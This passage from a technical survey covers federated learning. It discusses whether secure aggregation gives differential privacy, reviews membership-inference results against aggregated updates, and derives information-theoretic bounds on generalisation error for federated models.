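DP rules out such cases, and secure aggregation would provide DP without added noise if the other clients' updates could serve as the noise. Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, work out when this happens. They start from the counterexample of Elkordy and colleagues, in which one client's update has nonzero entries where all the others have zeros, so nothing in the sum hides those entries.

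Zhang and colleagues derive a necessary condition from this. In FedSGD, every possible sum is a linear combination of the gradients of individual records. Suppose a client replaces one record with another whose gradient is not a linear combination of the existing ones. Any batch that includes the new record then produces a sum that had probability zero with the old one. No finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities, so δ would have to be at least the probability that the batch includes the record. For batches of 32 from 1,200 records, that is 2.7%, whereas a typical δ is 0.001%.

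Large models usually fail this condition. In a network with 90,000 weights, the gradients from twenty clients with 1,200 images each span at most 24,000 dimensions, so the gradient of a new image will usually add a direction. A dishonest server can also create such directions by sending different models to different clients, according to Zhang and colleagues. Meeting the condition is also not enough, because with ordinary batches the sum takes only finitely many values, and a new record can produce other values.

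They prove that aggregation does give DP in a special case. Each client must weight its records' gradients by normally distributed random numbers instead of choosing a batch, and the weights must make its update vary in every direction. Under ideal conditions the guarantee is strong. For 20 clients with 10,000 records each, a model of 1,000 weights, noise equivalent to batches of 32, and gradients of equal length that vary equally in all directions, their formula gives an ε of about 0.11 for one round, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

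But a client with n records has only n gradients, so its update can vary in every direction only if it holds at least as many records as the model has weights, or at least a million records for a million-weight network. A second version of the theorem only requires the update to vary in every direction within a smaller space that contains every client's gradients. Gradients of large networks tend to concentrate in such a space, but checking that none falls outside it would require collecting every client's individual gradients, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

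The attacker in these arguments knows all the other records, as DP assumes. A server that knows only the data distribution cannot always recognise an unusual sum, so the failure of DP does not prove that a real server can carry out an attack.

### Attacks on summed updates

The experiments in *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* use a server with more realistic knowledge. The server knows the global model and the data distribution, but not the other clients' records. It has to decide which of two possible updates from one client went into the sum for a single round.

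If the sum of the other clients' updates is roughly normal, the difficulty of telling two candidate updates apart depends only on the distance Δ between them, measured in standard deviations of that sum. The attacker can keep both the false positive rate and the false negative rate at Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With d weights and m other clients, the paper shows that Δ is at least 2√(d/m) for the most distinguishable pair, if an update can be any vector up to a common maximum length. For 210 weights and 59 other clients, Δ is at least 3.8, so both error rates are at most 3%. For 7,850 weights and 89 other clients, Δ is at least 19, and the attacker is almost never wrong.

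The experiments cover the first round of FedAvg with 60, 70 or 90 of 100 clients. One model had 210 weights and was trained on census data, and the other had 7,850 weights and was trained on images of handwritten digits. The server simulated 25,000 client updates to estimate their mean and covariance, then searched 5,000 simulated updates for the census data, or 1,000 for the digits, for the pair easiest to tell apart. On the census data, the server achieved false positive and false negative rates that were both about 0.5%, and on the digits both were lower. Having 90 clients instead of 60 helped very little. Even for ε = 7, δ would have had to exceed 0.1. With 5,000 trials the test cannot detect an ε much above 7, so the true value may be higher.

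The title overstates what the attack achieves. The server tells apart two complete updates chosen to be as different as possible, not two that differ by one person's record. The result shows that one round of secure aggregation does not give client-level DP, but the server might still be unable to tell whether a particular patient's record was in the data.

The result is also closer to the theory of Elkordy and colleagues than it seems. The Gaussian term in their bound is roughly d*/(2K), so it depends on nearly the same ratio of dimensions to clients. With 60 clients, this term is 1.8 nats if d* = 210 and about 59 nats if d* = 7,065, the maximum for the linear digit classifier. Neither figure is small when an attacker only has to choose between two updates.

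A server can also combine information from several rounds. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a passive attack in which the server computes a linear score from the sum of the clients' updates in each round, for example one that tends to be high when a given record was used in training. Because the score is linear, the score of the sum is the sum of the clients' scores, so a server that knows who took part in each round can estimate each client's score from many rounds. Separating a few such scores gave more accurate membership inference than separating the complete updates.

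Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026), in *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, looked for patterns of gene activity shared across immune cell types in a small medical dataset of blood samples from 261 people with and without lupus. Each site summarises its donors with ten patterns, and a coordinator merges the summaries. To infer whether a person's data was used, the attacker measures how well the patterns reproduce that data, because they fit the people they were computed from slightly better than others.

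Faes and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member of the training data scores higher than a random non-member. It was 0.906 when the coordinator saw each site's patterns and 0.609 when it saw only the merged patterns, which they assume is all it would see with secure aggregation. The AUC is also an attacker's success rate at telling one member from one non-member, so the two-candidate bound can be used in reverse to find the minimum leakage consistent with that success rate. The unconditional leakage about a typical donor is therefore at least roughly 0.38 nats for an AUC of 0.906, and at least 0.024 nats for 0.609.

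When the number of donors per site fell from 130 to 20, the exposure from a single site's patterns rose from an AUC of 0.61 to 0.98, because ten patterns can fit 20 people much more closely than 130. Secure aggregation therefore helps small sites most. Even with it, the merged patterns revealed information about groups. A classifier that used them predicted donors' self-reported ancestry with an AUC of 0.81 and their sex with an AUC of 0.65.

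Faes and colleagues modelled secure aggregation without running the cryptography, and they describe 0.609 as the result of one standard attack, not a worst-case limit. In a real implementation, the coordinator would also see more than the ten merged patterns. Adding up the sites' summaries would not produce those patterns, because each site's patterns have their own orientation. The sites would instead have to add up larger matrices that describe how genes vary together, and the coordinator would see that sum.

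An attack may do poorly because the attacker knew too little. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) studies attacks on the mean of n normal records with d coordinates, published with added noise of ρ standard deviations per coordinate. An attacker who knows the distribution succeeds once d is roughly n + n²ρ². An attacker who must learn the distribution from samples may need about n + n²ρ² of them, while existing attacks use only a number proportional to n. With 1,000 records and ρ = 0.5, that means about 250,000 samples may be needed, while existing attacks use about 1,000. Tests based on existing attacks may therefore understate the risk, most of all when public data make the distribution easy to learn.

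### Average and worst-case measures

The threshold that Haghifam and colleagues describe is also good evidence for mutual information. In their setting, the unconditional leakage about a record is approximately

d / ( 2(n + n²ρ²) )

This is half a nat when d = n + n²ρ², which is the point where the bound ½ + √(I/2) reaches 1 and stops giving any protection. For well-behaved data and an attacker who knows the distribution but not the other records, a small mutual information rules out successful attacks and a large one means they are possible.

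Mutual information is also easy to calculate in simple models, and it takes into account the protection that variation in other clients' data already provides. DP usually requires added noise, which can make results much less accurate. Faes and colleagues found that noise for donor-level DP destroyed their patterns at any useful ε, because they had only a few hundred donors. For studies of that size, an average guarantee may be the only practical one.

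Pointwise maximal leakage is a compromise. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, define it separately for each output y:

ℓ(y) = ln maxₓ P(x|y)/P(x)

The quantity ℓ(y) is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output y can improve an attacker's chance of guessing any property of the secret. Bounding ℓ(y) for every output also bounds the mutual information, but the converse is false. Of the two systems that each leak 0.0050 nats about a bit, the noisy one has ℓ(y) = ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095 for every output. The other has ℓ(y) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when it reveals the bit and zero when it reveals nothing. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) recommends ℓ(y) because averages can severely underestimate the risk from rare but revealing outputs.

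Saeidian and colleagues also propose a looser guarantee, in which ℓ(y) may exceed ε for outputs with a total probability of at most δ. This guarantee can fail when outputs are merged, because a revealing output and one with leakage close to ε may together form an output that is more probable than δ and still leaks more than ε. Their alternative limits the leakage of every event with a probability of at least δ, and this limit still holds after any further processing of the output.

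Like mutual information, pointwise maximal leakage depends on an assumed data distribution, and records that almost never occur can dominate it. For the mean of n normal records, it equals ½ ln(n/(n−1)) + g²/2, where g is the distance of the published mean from its expected value, in standard deviations of the mean. When g is 1, the leakage exceeds half a nat however many records there are. The record that gives this maximum lies √n standard deviations of a single record from the average, which is ten for n = 100. Because g can be arbitrarily large, no finite cap holds for all outputs. Saeidian and colleagues restrict their analysis to quantities with finitely many values, where the measure is always finite, but a rare diagnosis or an unusual image can still make it large.

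Zhang and colleagues propose a way to get DP with less added noise. Each client computes the clipped gradient of each of its records, calculates how much its update varies in each direction, and adds noise only where that variation falls below a set minimum. Protection in the common directions then comes mostly from the randomness of training, and the added noise protects the directions in which a single unusual record would otherwise stand out.

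## From mutual information to generalisation error

A model usually has a lower loss on a record it was trained on than on a new one, because the training record influenced the weights. Mutual information bounds how strong that influence can be, so it also bounds the difference in loss.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose one client trains weights W on n independent records from one distribution, and let Z′ be a new record from the same distribution. The generalisation error is the average over the n records of

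gᵢ = E[ℓ(W,Z′)] − E[ℓ(W,Zᵢ)]

The new record Z′ is independent of the weights, while Zᵢ helped to produce them. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which the MINE estimator also uses, therefore gives, for any function f:

I(Zᵢ;W) ≥ E[f(W,Zᵢ)] − ln E[e^f(W,Z′)]

Let f be −s·ℓ for some positive number s. The proof also needs the loss to be sub-Gaussian with parameter R, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation R. Formally, the condition is that for every s

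ln E[e^(−s·ℓ(W,Z′))] ≤ −s·E[ℓ(W,Z′)] + s²R²/2

Putting this into the inequality gives

I(Zᵢ;W) ≥ s·gᵢ − s²R²/2

The right-hand side is largest at s = gᵢ/R², where it equals gᵢ²/(2R²). (If gᵢ is negative, a negative s does the same job.) Solving for gᵢ and averaging over the records gives

|generalisation error| ≤ (1/n) · Σᵢ √( 2R² · I(Zᵢ;W) )

A loss between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's error rate, has R = ½. If the weights leak 0.0050 nats about each record, the expected error rate on new data is within 5 percentage points of the rate on the training data. This bound uses unconditional leakage.

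### From the whole dataset to single records

Russo and Zou started with a problem in data analysis: someone who looks at the data before choosing which result to report will tend to choose one that looks better than it is. They bounded this bias for a choice among finitely many models, using the information that the choice gives about the training losses of all of them. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to infinitely many models and derived a simpler bound:

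|generalisation error| ≤ √( 2R² · I(S;W) / n )

Their proof applies the steps above to the average loss over the whole dataset S. Because the records are independent, that average has a sub-Gaussian parameter of R/√n. Russo and Zou's quantity is never larger than I(S;W), but I(S;W) is much easier to work with. For example, if an analyst uses 1,000 records to choose among 1,000 fixed classifiers, the choice carries at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information about the records, so the chosen classifier's true error rate is on average at most 5.9 percentage points higher than its error rate on those records.

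These are bounds on an average over many training runs, and individual runs can be much worse. Xu and Raginsky also calculate how many records are enough to keep the gap below α with probability 1 − β:

n = (8R²/α²) · ( I(S;W)/β + ln(2/β) )

For an error rate, with α and β both 0.05, this is about 3,000 records if the weights carry no information about the data and about 83,000 if they carry five nats. The formula divides the mutual information by β because mutual information is an average, and a small average still allows rare runs to reveal a lot about the data, as in the "name-and-shame" algorithm.

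Bu and colleagues introduced the bound with one term per record. When the records are independent, it is never worse than the whole-dataset bound. By the chain rule, I(S;W) is the sum of the leakages about each record conditioned on the earlier ones, and for independent records this conditioning cannot reduce the leakage. The unconditional leakages about the individual records therefore add up to at most I(S;W). The square root is concave, so the average of the roots is at most the root of the average, which gives the whole-dataset bound.

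The per-record bound can be much tighter than the whole-dataset bound. If W is the XOR of two independent fair bits, I(S;W) is 0.69 nats and the whole-dataset bound on an error rate is 42 percentage points. But W is independent of each bit separately, so the per-record bound is zero, the correct value. A more practical example is the mean of n normal records. The mean is an exact function of the data, so I(S;W) is infinite and the whole-dataset bound is useless, while the leakage about each record is only ½ ln(n/(n−1)). *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026), which maps how the known bounds relate to one another, attributes the improvement to bounding each record's difference in loss separately.

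The per-record quantity is also easier to estimate, because the dimension of a single record does not grow with n. Bu and colleagues trained a two-weight classifier on each of 5,000 independent datasets and estimated I(Zᵢ;W) from the results. The estimated bound fell with n in much the same way as the true gap.

### How tight the bound is

For the Gaussian mean with squared loss, the model's expected loss is σ²(1 + 1/n) on new data and σ²(1 − 1/n) on its training records, so the generalisation error is exactly 2σ²/n. The squared loss is not sub-Gaussian, because it has a heavy upper tail. Bu and colleagues point out that an upper bound on the generalisation error needs only the lower tail, since the proof then uses only positive values of s. The squared loss cannot go below zero, so its lower tail is light, and the bound becomes

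σ² (1 + 1/n) · √( 2 ln( n/(n−1) ) )

With 100 records and σ = 1, the bound is 0.143, about seven times the true gap of 0.020. The ratio grows with more data because the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the true gap in proportion to 1/n.

The square root gives the bound the wrong rate. The leakage per record is about 1/(2n) and the true gap is about four times that, so a bound proportional to the leakage itself would have the right rate. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, derive bounds of this kind under an extra condition, roughly that a model that is worse on average than the best one rarely beats it by much on a single record.

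Another example by Bu and colleagues shows that the square root is necessary without such a condition. The records are standard normal points in the plane, the model is a unit vector w, the loss is −⟨w,Z⟩, and training picks the direction of the records' mean. The true gap is √(π/(2n)), or 0.125 for 100 records. For large n the leakage per record is about π/(4n), so with R = 1 the bound is also about √(π/(2n)).

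### The bound for a federated model

Yagli and colleagues apply the per-record bound to the global model. For K clients with n records each,

|generalisation error| ≤ (1/(nK)) · Σₖ Σᵢ √( 2R² · I(Z(k,i);Ŵ) )

The proof compares each record with a new one from the same client, so the clients' data can have different distributions. For the same reason, the bound covers new records only from clients that took part in training.

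In the Gaussian example with ten clients and ten records each, the global model is the mean of all 100 records, so the bound is again 0.143. The bound treats the system as if one server had trained on the pooled data, and any benefit from having many clients affects it only through I(Z(k,i);Ŵ).

That term is difficult to control. A system designer can limit how many bits each client sends or set how much noise it adds, which limits the information in the local model W(k). But the information in Ŵ depends on what all the clients do and on how their data vary. The data processing inequality allows the local leakage to replace the global leakage in the bound, but, as Barnes and colleagues pointed out, this loses the benefit of having many clients. In the Gaussian example, the replacement raises the bound to 0.464, and it stays near 0.46 however many clients join.

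They also proved that if the loss is convex and each client minimises its own training loss, the generalisation error of the global model is at most the average of the local models' errors. In the example that average is 0.2, ten times the true gap, and it does not depend on K either.

Mutual information does not reflect the benefit of averaging because it does not depend on the scale of the weights. Dividing a client's weights by K, as averaging does, removes no information about the client's records, but the loss depends on how far the weights move.

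### Changing one client moves the average by 1/K

Barnes and colleagues therefore bound the effect on the loss first and bring in mutual information afterwards. Take the squared loss in one dimension. Replace record Z(k,i) with a new record Z′, and call the resulting models W′(k) and Ŵ′. On average, the original model does as well on Z(k,i) as the altered one does on Z′, because each has trained on the record in question. The gap for this record is then

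E[ (Ŵ − Z′)² − (Ŵ′ − Z′)² ] = E[ Ŵ² − Ŵ′² ] + 2·E[ Z′(Ŵ′ − Ŵ) ]

The two global models have the same distribution, so the difference between their squares averages to zero. The last term is linear in the weights. Only client k's model has changed, so Ŵ′ − Ŵ = (W′(k) − W(k))/K, and the whole gap is 1/K times the same expression for the local model. Averaging over all records gives an exact result:

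generalisation error of Ŵ = (1/K) · average generalisation error of the local models

In the Gaussian example this is 0.2/10 = 0.020, the true value. Applying the per-record bound to each local model then gives

generalisation error of Ŵ ≤ (1/(nK²)) · Σₖ Σᵢ √( 2R² · I(Z(k,i);W(k)) )

which contains only local leakages and still improves as more clients join. (For the squared loss, the one-sided version replaces the sub-Gaussian one.) Barnes and colleagues assume that all clients draw from the same distribution, but the steps above need only that Z′ has the same distribution as the record it replaces.

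The argument works for any Bregman divergence, the amount by which a convex function F at w exceeds its tangent at z:

D(w,z) = F(w) − F(z) − ⟨∇F(z), w − z⟩

Choosing F(w) = ‖w‖² gives the squared distance. The F(w) terms cancel on average, as the squares did, and only linear terms remain.

For ten records per client and unit variance, the bounds compare as follows:

| | 10 clients | 100 clients |
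|---|---|---|
| True generalisation error | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| Barnes and colleagues' bound | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| Direct bound, using the leakage from Ŵ | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Direct bound with local leakage substituted | 0.464 | 0.460 |

The new bound is about two and a half times the true value for any number of clients, because the per-record bound on each local model gives 0.505 when the true local gap is 0.2. The true gap was already proportional to 1/K, so Barnes and colleagues improved the guarantee, not the training method.

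*A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2026) addresses the problem of scale by replacing mutual information with the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become another, so it shrinks when averaging reduces a client's influence. The bound requires a Lipschitz loss, which changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. The bound falls at the same rate as the true generalisation gap when the task is to estimate a Gaussian mean from records in nested groups.

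### Linear models and other losses

The Bregman losses above measure the distance between the model and a record, so the weights must have the same dimension as the data. This suits mean estimation but few other problems. Barnes and colleagues also cover linear models, which predict a number y from inputs x as ⟨x,w⟩, with loss D(⟨x,w⟩,y). Least-squares regression is the main example.

The terms that cancelled before no longer cancel, because they now involve the prediction F(⟨x′,Ŵ⟩) for the new input x′. Only one of the two global models was trained on x′, so the two predictions have different distributions. To fill this gap in the proof, Barnes and colleagues assume that the difference between these terms for the global model is at most 1/K times the difference for the local model. They found no exceptions in least-squares simulations, but they leave open when the assumption holds in general.

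The assumption provably holds for least squares when y is a linear function of x plus independent noise. Each client's estimate is then unbiased whatever its inputs, so the cross terms between different clients average to zero. The remaining difference is positive and shrinks by 1/K², which is more than the assumption requires. The argument does not cover biased estimates, such as those from training that pulls the weights towards zero.

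This setting includes the regression that Barnes and colleagues simulated. Each client had ten points with y = x·w₀ + noise, where x, w₀ and the noise were standard normal and w₀ was the same for every client. Each client fitted its own slope, and the server averaged the slopes. The researchers repeated this a million times and sorted the values into bins to estimate the mutual information. Their bound was much closer to the true generalisation error than the direct bound was, and it fell faster as clients were added. The true error for K clients can be calculated exactly as 0.2/K + 0.025/K², which gives 0.225 for one client and 0.0203 for ten, slightly less than a tenth as much.

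For neural networks and other nonlinear models, Barnes and colleagues have a weaker result. If the loss is Lipschitz with constant C, and each local model lies within an average distance σ₀ of its own mean, the generalisation error is at most 2Cσ₀/K. This bound keeps the factor of 1/K but has no mutual information term, so limiting what clients send tightens it only if the local models also vary less as a result.

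*Generalization in Federated Learning* extends the 1/K factor to supersample CMI, the information the weights give about which of two known candidate records a client used. It also proves a bound that can fall as fast as 1/K² for smooth, strongly convex losses when every local model has zero training loss. These conditions rarely hold together. Under strong convexity each record has exactly one best weight vector, so a client can fit several independent records perfectly only if they all share the same best weights. The local model then does not depend on which records the client drew, and the generalisation error is zero anyway.

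### Limits on communication

Barnes and colleagues' bound turns a limit on communication into a limit on overfitting. If each client can send only B bits, its local model has at most 2^B possible values and carries at most B·ln 2 nats about its dataset. For the losses covered by the theorem, with R as the sub-Gaussian parameter, this gives

generalisation error ≤ (1/K) · √( 2 ln 2 · R² · B / n )

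A limit of this kind also removes the problem of infinite information for exact, real-valued models. (A similar corollary covers clients that satisfy differential privacy.)

Suppose ten clients have 1,000 records each and R = ½. If each client sends 100 weights of 32 bits, the bound is 0.105. If each sends a million weights of 16 bits, the bound is 7.4, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. The bound counts every bit a client could send, whether or not it carries information about the data, so it is far too loose for a typical neural network.

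### More than one round

From the second round on, changing one client's earlier record also changes the other clients' updates, so the simple 1/K argument no longer works.

Barnes and colleagues avoid this by assuming that clients use new records in every round and by bounding a different quantity. For each round t, they compare the global model's expected loss on new data with its loss on the records that the clients used in that round. Then they average these gaps over all T rounds. If Z(t,k) is the data client k uses in round t and Wₜ(k) is the local model it produces, the average gap is at most

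(1/T) · Σₜ (1/K²) · Σₖ √( 2R² · I(Z(t,k);Wₜ(k)) )

Barnes and colleagues expect this to be a conservative substitute for the generalisation error of the final model on all its training data, because the gap should shrink as the model sees more data. That is true in the running-mean version of the Gaussian example, where the average over rounds is 0.0059 and the model after ten rounds has a generalisation error of 0.0020. But the substitute could be too low if later training amplified the influence of early records, because it compares each round's records only with that round's model.

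Yagli and colleagues' multi-round bound has a similar limitation. It covers only the latest model and the latest round's records, because they consider the current model's fit to the newest data to be what matters.

Sefidgaran, Chor and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Generalization Error Analysis of Federated Learning*, bound the error of the final model on all the records. They split the training into K·T local runs, one for each client in each round, and replace one local model at a time with a compressed version. Let I(k,t) be the information that the compressed model from client k in round t gives about the records in that run, conditional on the previous global model. If the compression changes the generalisation error by at most δ on average, then

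generalisation error ≤ √( (2R²/(nK)) · Σₖ Σₜ I(k,t) ) + δ

Compression is necessary because an exact model with real-valued weights can carry infinite information. The number of clients, K, enters the bound through compression. An error in one client's model changes the next average by only 1/K as much, so with more clients the compression can be coarser and the compressed model carries less information. The bound depends only on the sum over clients and rounds, so some clients can overfit if other clients' models carry less information.

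### How often clients should communicate

If every local run carries the same amount of information I, the square root becomes √(2R²·T·I/n), which is ten times as large for 100 rounds as for one. Because the total number of records is fixed, each run uses fewer records when there are more rounds, so the information per run may fall and offset part of this increase.

Sefidgaran and colleagues derive how the bound depends on T for support vector machines, linear classifiers that aim to separate two classes by a wide margin. The dependence is set by q, the factor by which one round of local training changes the distance between two starting models. If q is below 1, local training pulls models together and the effect of early rounds fades. For q = 0.9, the bound never exceeds about 2.3 times its one-round value, apart from logarithmic factors. If q is 1, the effect of early rounds persists and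 the bound grows like √T.

The bound is also smaller than the one for centralised training by a factor of about √(ln K / K). Sefidgaran and colleagues say this suggests that the generalisation error itself falls faster in the federated case, but comparing two upper bounds cannot establish this. In the Gaussian example, federated and centralised training give identical models, yet Barnes and colleagues' bound was smaller than the direct bound.

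An upper bound that grows with T does not prove that the true gap grows too, so the experiments matter more here. Sefidgaran and colleagues trained support vector machines to tell the digits 1 and 6 apart, with 100 images per client and 10, 20 or 50 clients. They kept the total number of images and training steps fixed and changed only how often the server averaged the models. The generalisation error rose with the number of rounds for every number of clients. The training loss kept falling, but the loss on new data barely improved after five rounds.

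Sefidgaran and colleagues saw the same pattern with ResNet-56, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The loss on new data was lowest at around 100 rounds and rose beyond that. The amount of training was the same throughout, so the increase came from averaging more often. A single round gives the smallest generalisation error, but its training loss is too high, so an intermediate number of rounds is best. They have no way to find this number before training.

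Chor, Sefidgaran and Zaidi had earlier reached a similar conclusion for Bregman losses and gradient steps on one record at a time in *More Communication Does Not Result in Smaller Generalization Error in Federated Learning* (2023). They described Barnes and colleagues' average over rounds as a proxy for the true generalisation error.

The main analysis by Sefidgaran and colleagues assumes that a client uses each record in only one round. They extend the theory to clients that reuse records, but the information term then includes all of the client's later local models, which can contain much more information about a record than the model from a single round.

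### Data that arrive over time

*On the Generalization Gap of Streaming Federated Learning with Markovian Data* (Kavian, Sefidgaran et al., 2026) extends these results to clients that train on sequences, such as sensor readings or text. Successive observations depend on each other, so a sequence of observations contains less independent information than the same number of separate records. Changing one word in a text can also change the words that follow, and it affects the loss on every later prediction that uses that word as context.

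Their bound for next-token prediction grows with the square root of the mixing time, which is roughly how long a sequence takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. The bound also scales as √(T/N), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of sequences per client, and falls roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of clients.

The bound increases much faster with the context length, the number of earlier tokens the model uses for a prediction. It is proportional to the cube of this length for linear predictors and to the square for models with self-attention, the mechanism used in current language models. At a context of 1,000 tokens, these factors are a billion and a million, respectively. Kavian and colleagues derive a refined bound that depends less strongly on context length, which applies when the sequences mix quickly enough.

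They tested the effects of collaboration and communication frequency by training a small GPT-style model on children's stories and forecasting air quality and electricity use. They report training and test errors as well as the gap between them, because a model with a smaller gap can still have a higher test error.

The data distribution can also change during training. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift* (2025) bounds the error of a model trained on a mixture of current and older records. The bound keeps the sum over clients divided by K², and for the older records it adds the relative entropy between the old and the current distribution. This term does not depend on how much the weights reveal about the records, so once the data have changed, the bound does not guarantee a small error even for a model that leaks nothing.

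## Generalising to new records and to new clients

A model that copies a single record into its weights can make the bounds of the previous section infinite, even if it generalises well. Suppose the records are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, labelled "high" if they are above 0.5. A learner that does not know this cut-off uses the smallest "high" number in its training data as its threshold. With 100 records, it makes no training errors and misclassifies about 1% of new numbers. But the threshold is an exact copy of one record, and each record has about a 1% chance of being the one copied. I(Zᵢ;W) is therefore infinite for every record, and so is the per-record bound.

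In *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) point out that a single record from a continuous distribution holds infinite information. An algorithm that reveals one record exactly therefore has infinite mutual information with its training data, even though revealing it does little harm to generalisation.

### Two candidates and a coin

Their solution is to measure how well someone could recognise the training records, instead of how much they could reconstruct. Take n pairs of candidate records, all independent draws from the same distribution. For each pair, a fair coin Uᵢ decides which candidate goes into the training data. The supersample CMI is the information that the weights give about the coins to someone who knows all the candidates:

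I(W; U₁,…,Uₙ | all 2n candidates)

The coin flip that selects each training record from its pair of candidates carries at most ln 2 nats, so the supersample CMI of n records cannot exceed n ln 2 nats. A model that reveals k records and nothing about the others has a supersample CMI of k ln 2 nats, however many digits the records have. The unused candidates need to exist only in the analysis.

An unused candidate is a new record, so the generalisation error is the average loss on the unused candidates minus the average loss on the used ones. If the weights were independent of the coins, this difference would average zero. For a loss between 0 and 1, the difference for each pair lies between −1 and 1, which makes it sub-Gaussian with parameter 1. The Donsker–Varadhan argument then gives

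|generalisation error| ≤ √( 2·CMI/n )

In the threshold example, the learner picks the smallest "high" candidate that the coins put into the training data. That is the smallest "high" candidate overall with probability one half, the second smallest with probability one quarter, and so on. This distribution has an entropy of 2 bits, or 1.39 nats. The supersample CMI equals this entropy because the coins determine the threshold once the candidates are known. For 100 records, the bound is 0.17 and the true error is 0.01.

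Steinke and Zakynthinou have a sharper bound for models that fit their training data well:

expected loss on new data ≤ 2·(average training loss) + 3·CMI/n

The training loss is zero here, so this gives 0.042, about four times the true error for any large n.

Supersample CMI is still an average, so a small value does not rule out rare failures. It also does not simply add up over a series of analyses, such as federated rounds, in which each depends on the results of earlier ones.

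### Two gaps

The federated bounds so far compare training records with new records from the same clients. But many phones that receive a model never help to train it. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the clients as random draws from a population, each with its own data distribution, and splits the generalisation error into two gaps. The out-of-sample gap is the increase in loss from the participating clients' training records to new records of the same clients. The participation gap is the further increase from those new records to records of clients that never took part. It is zero if all clients have the same distribution.

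In the Gaussian example, suppose the clients' means vary across the population with variance τ², and each client's records vary around its own mean with variance σ². For squared loss, the global mean has an out-of-sample gap of 2σ²/(nK) and a participation gap of 2τ²/K. With K = 10 clients, n = 10 records each and both variances equal to 1, the gaps are 0.02 and 0.2. Collecting more records from the same clients shrinks only the out-of-sample gap.

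To measure both gaps, Yuan and colleagues set aside some of the clients entirely (20%, for example) and some of the records of every remaining client. Their federated models reached these accuracies, in percent:

| Task | Training records | New records, same clients | New clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Digits and letters | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 |
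| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Shakespeare text | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| Stack Overflow text | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 |

The participation gap is the smaller of the two gaps in every task except handwritten digits, where the error rate is 0.4% for known writers and 1.1% for new ones. Models that Yuan and colleagues trained centrally on the same clients' data had participation gaps of similar size, so the gap comes mainly from which clients' data was used in training rather than from the federated protocol.

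### Pairs of clients

*Generalization in Federated Learning* applies the supersample idea to both gaps. Each of the K places in training has two candidate clients from the population, and a coin V(k) decides which one takes part. Every candidate client has n pairs of candidate records, with a coin U(k,i) for each pair. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss on new clients differs from the average training loss by at most

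(1/K) · Σₖ √( 2·I(Ŵ;V(k)|·) ) + (1/(nK)) · Σₖ Σᵢ √( 2·I(Ŵ;U(k,i)|·) )

The dots stand for the candidate records for place k. They also include the record coins in the client term and the client coin in the record term. The client term bounds the participation gap by how much information the global model contains about which clients took part. The record term bounds the out-of-sample gap by how much information the model contains about which of their records those clients used. Inferring either the clients or the records is a form of membership inference, and a small mutual information limits how well it can succeed on average.

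The bound treats all of training as a single step from data to global model. It therefore covers any number of rounds and any rule for combining the local models, and it allows clients to reuse their records. Both terms are always finite, but each can reach √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which is too large to be useful for a loss between 0 and 1. A term falls below 1 only when the model reveals less than about half a nat of information per coin.

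The client term also measures more than the differences between clients. Even when all clients share one distribution, a client coin decides which of two datasets enters training, and someone who has both datasets may recognise the one that the client used. The coins can therefore still affect the model, contrary to what the paper says. In the Gaussian example with ten identical clients and ten records each, the client term is about 0.2, although the participation gap is zero. The paper's separate bound for identical clients, which has no client term, is still correct because it needs only the gap to be zero.

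### From weights to losses

A version of the bound that uses losses instead of weights avoids this problem. In the client term, it replaces Ŵ with the model's loss on a record that the candidate client did not train on. If all clients' data come from one distribution, this loss has the same distribution whether or not the client took part, so it carries no information about the coin. In the record term, this version replaces the weights with the model's loss on one of the two candidate records. By the data processing inequality, these losses carry no more information about the coins than the weights do.

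The change also makes the information easier to estimate. The loss is a single number, and for an error rate it is either 0 or 1, so we only need to count how often each loss occurs with each side of the coin. The true value is also at most one bit, whereas estimates of the information in a whole update ran to hundreds of bits, far more than could be certified from samples.

The paper then removes the square root. Let I_c be the average information about a client coin and I_r the average information about a record coin, both from single losses. Then

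expected loss on new clients ≤ C₁C₂ · (average training loss) + I_c/C₃ + C₁·I_r/C₄

The constants C₁ and C₃ must satisfy e^(−2C₁C₃) + e^(2C₃) ≤ 2, and the same condition links C₂ and C₄. With C₁ = C₂ = 2, the bound is 4.2·I_c + 8.3·I_r plus 4 times the training loss. Larger values of C₁ and C₂ allow larger C₃ and C₄, but they put more weight on the training loss.

This is a large improvement when the training loss is close to zero. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on its training records and misclassifies 5% of new records from the same clients. Its loss on one candidate has 0.0176 nats of mutual information with the coin. With zero training loss, C₂ can grow without limit, and the bound on the out-of-sample gap becomes I_r · 2/ln 2, or 5.1%. The paper's square-root version, which uses the difference between the losses on the two candidates, gives 26%. But if the training error is 20%,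 the version without the root exceeds 80% for C₁ = C₂ = 2.

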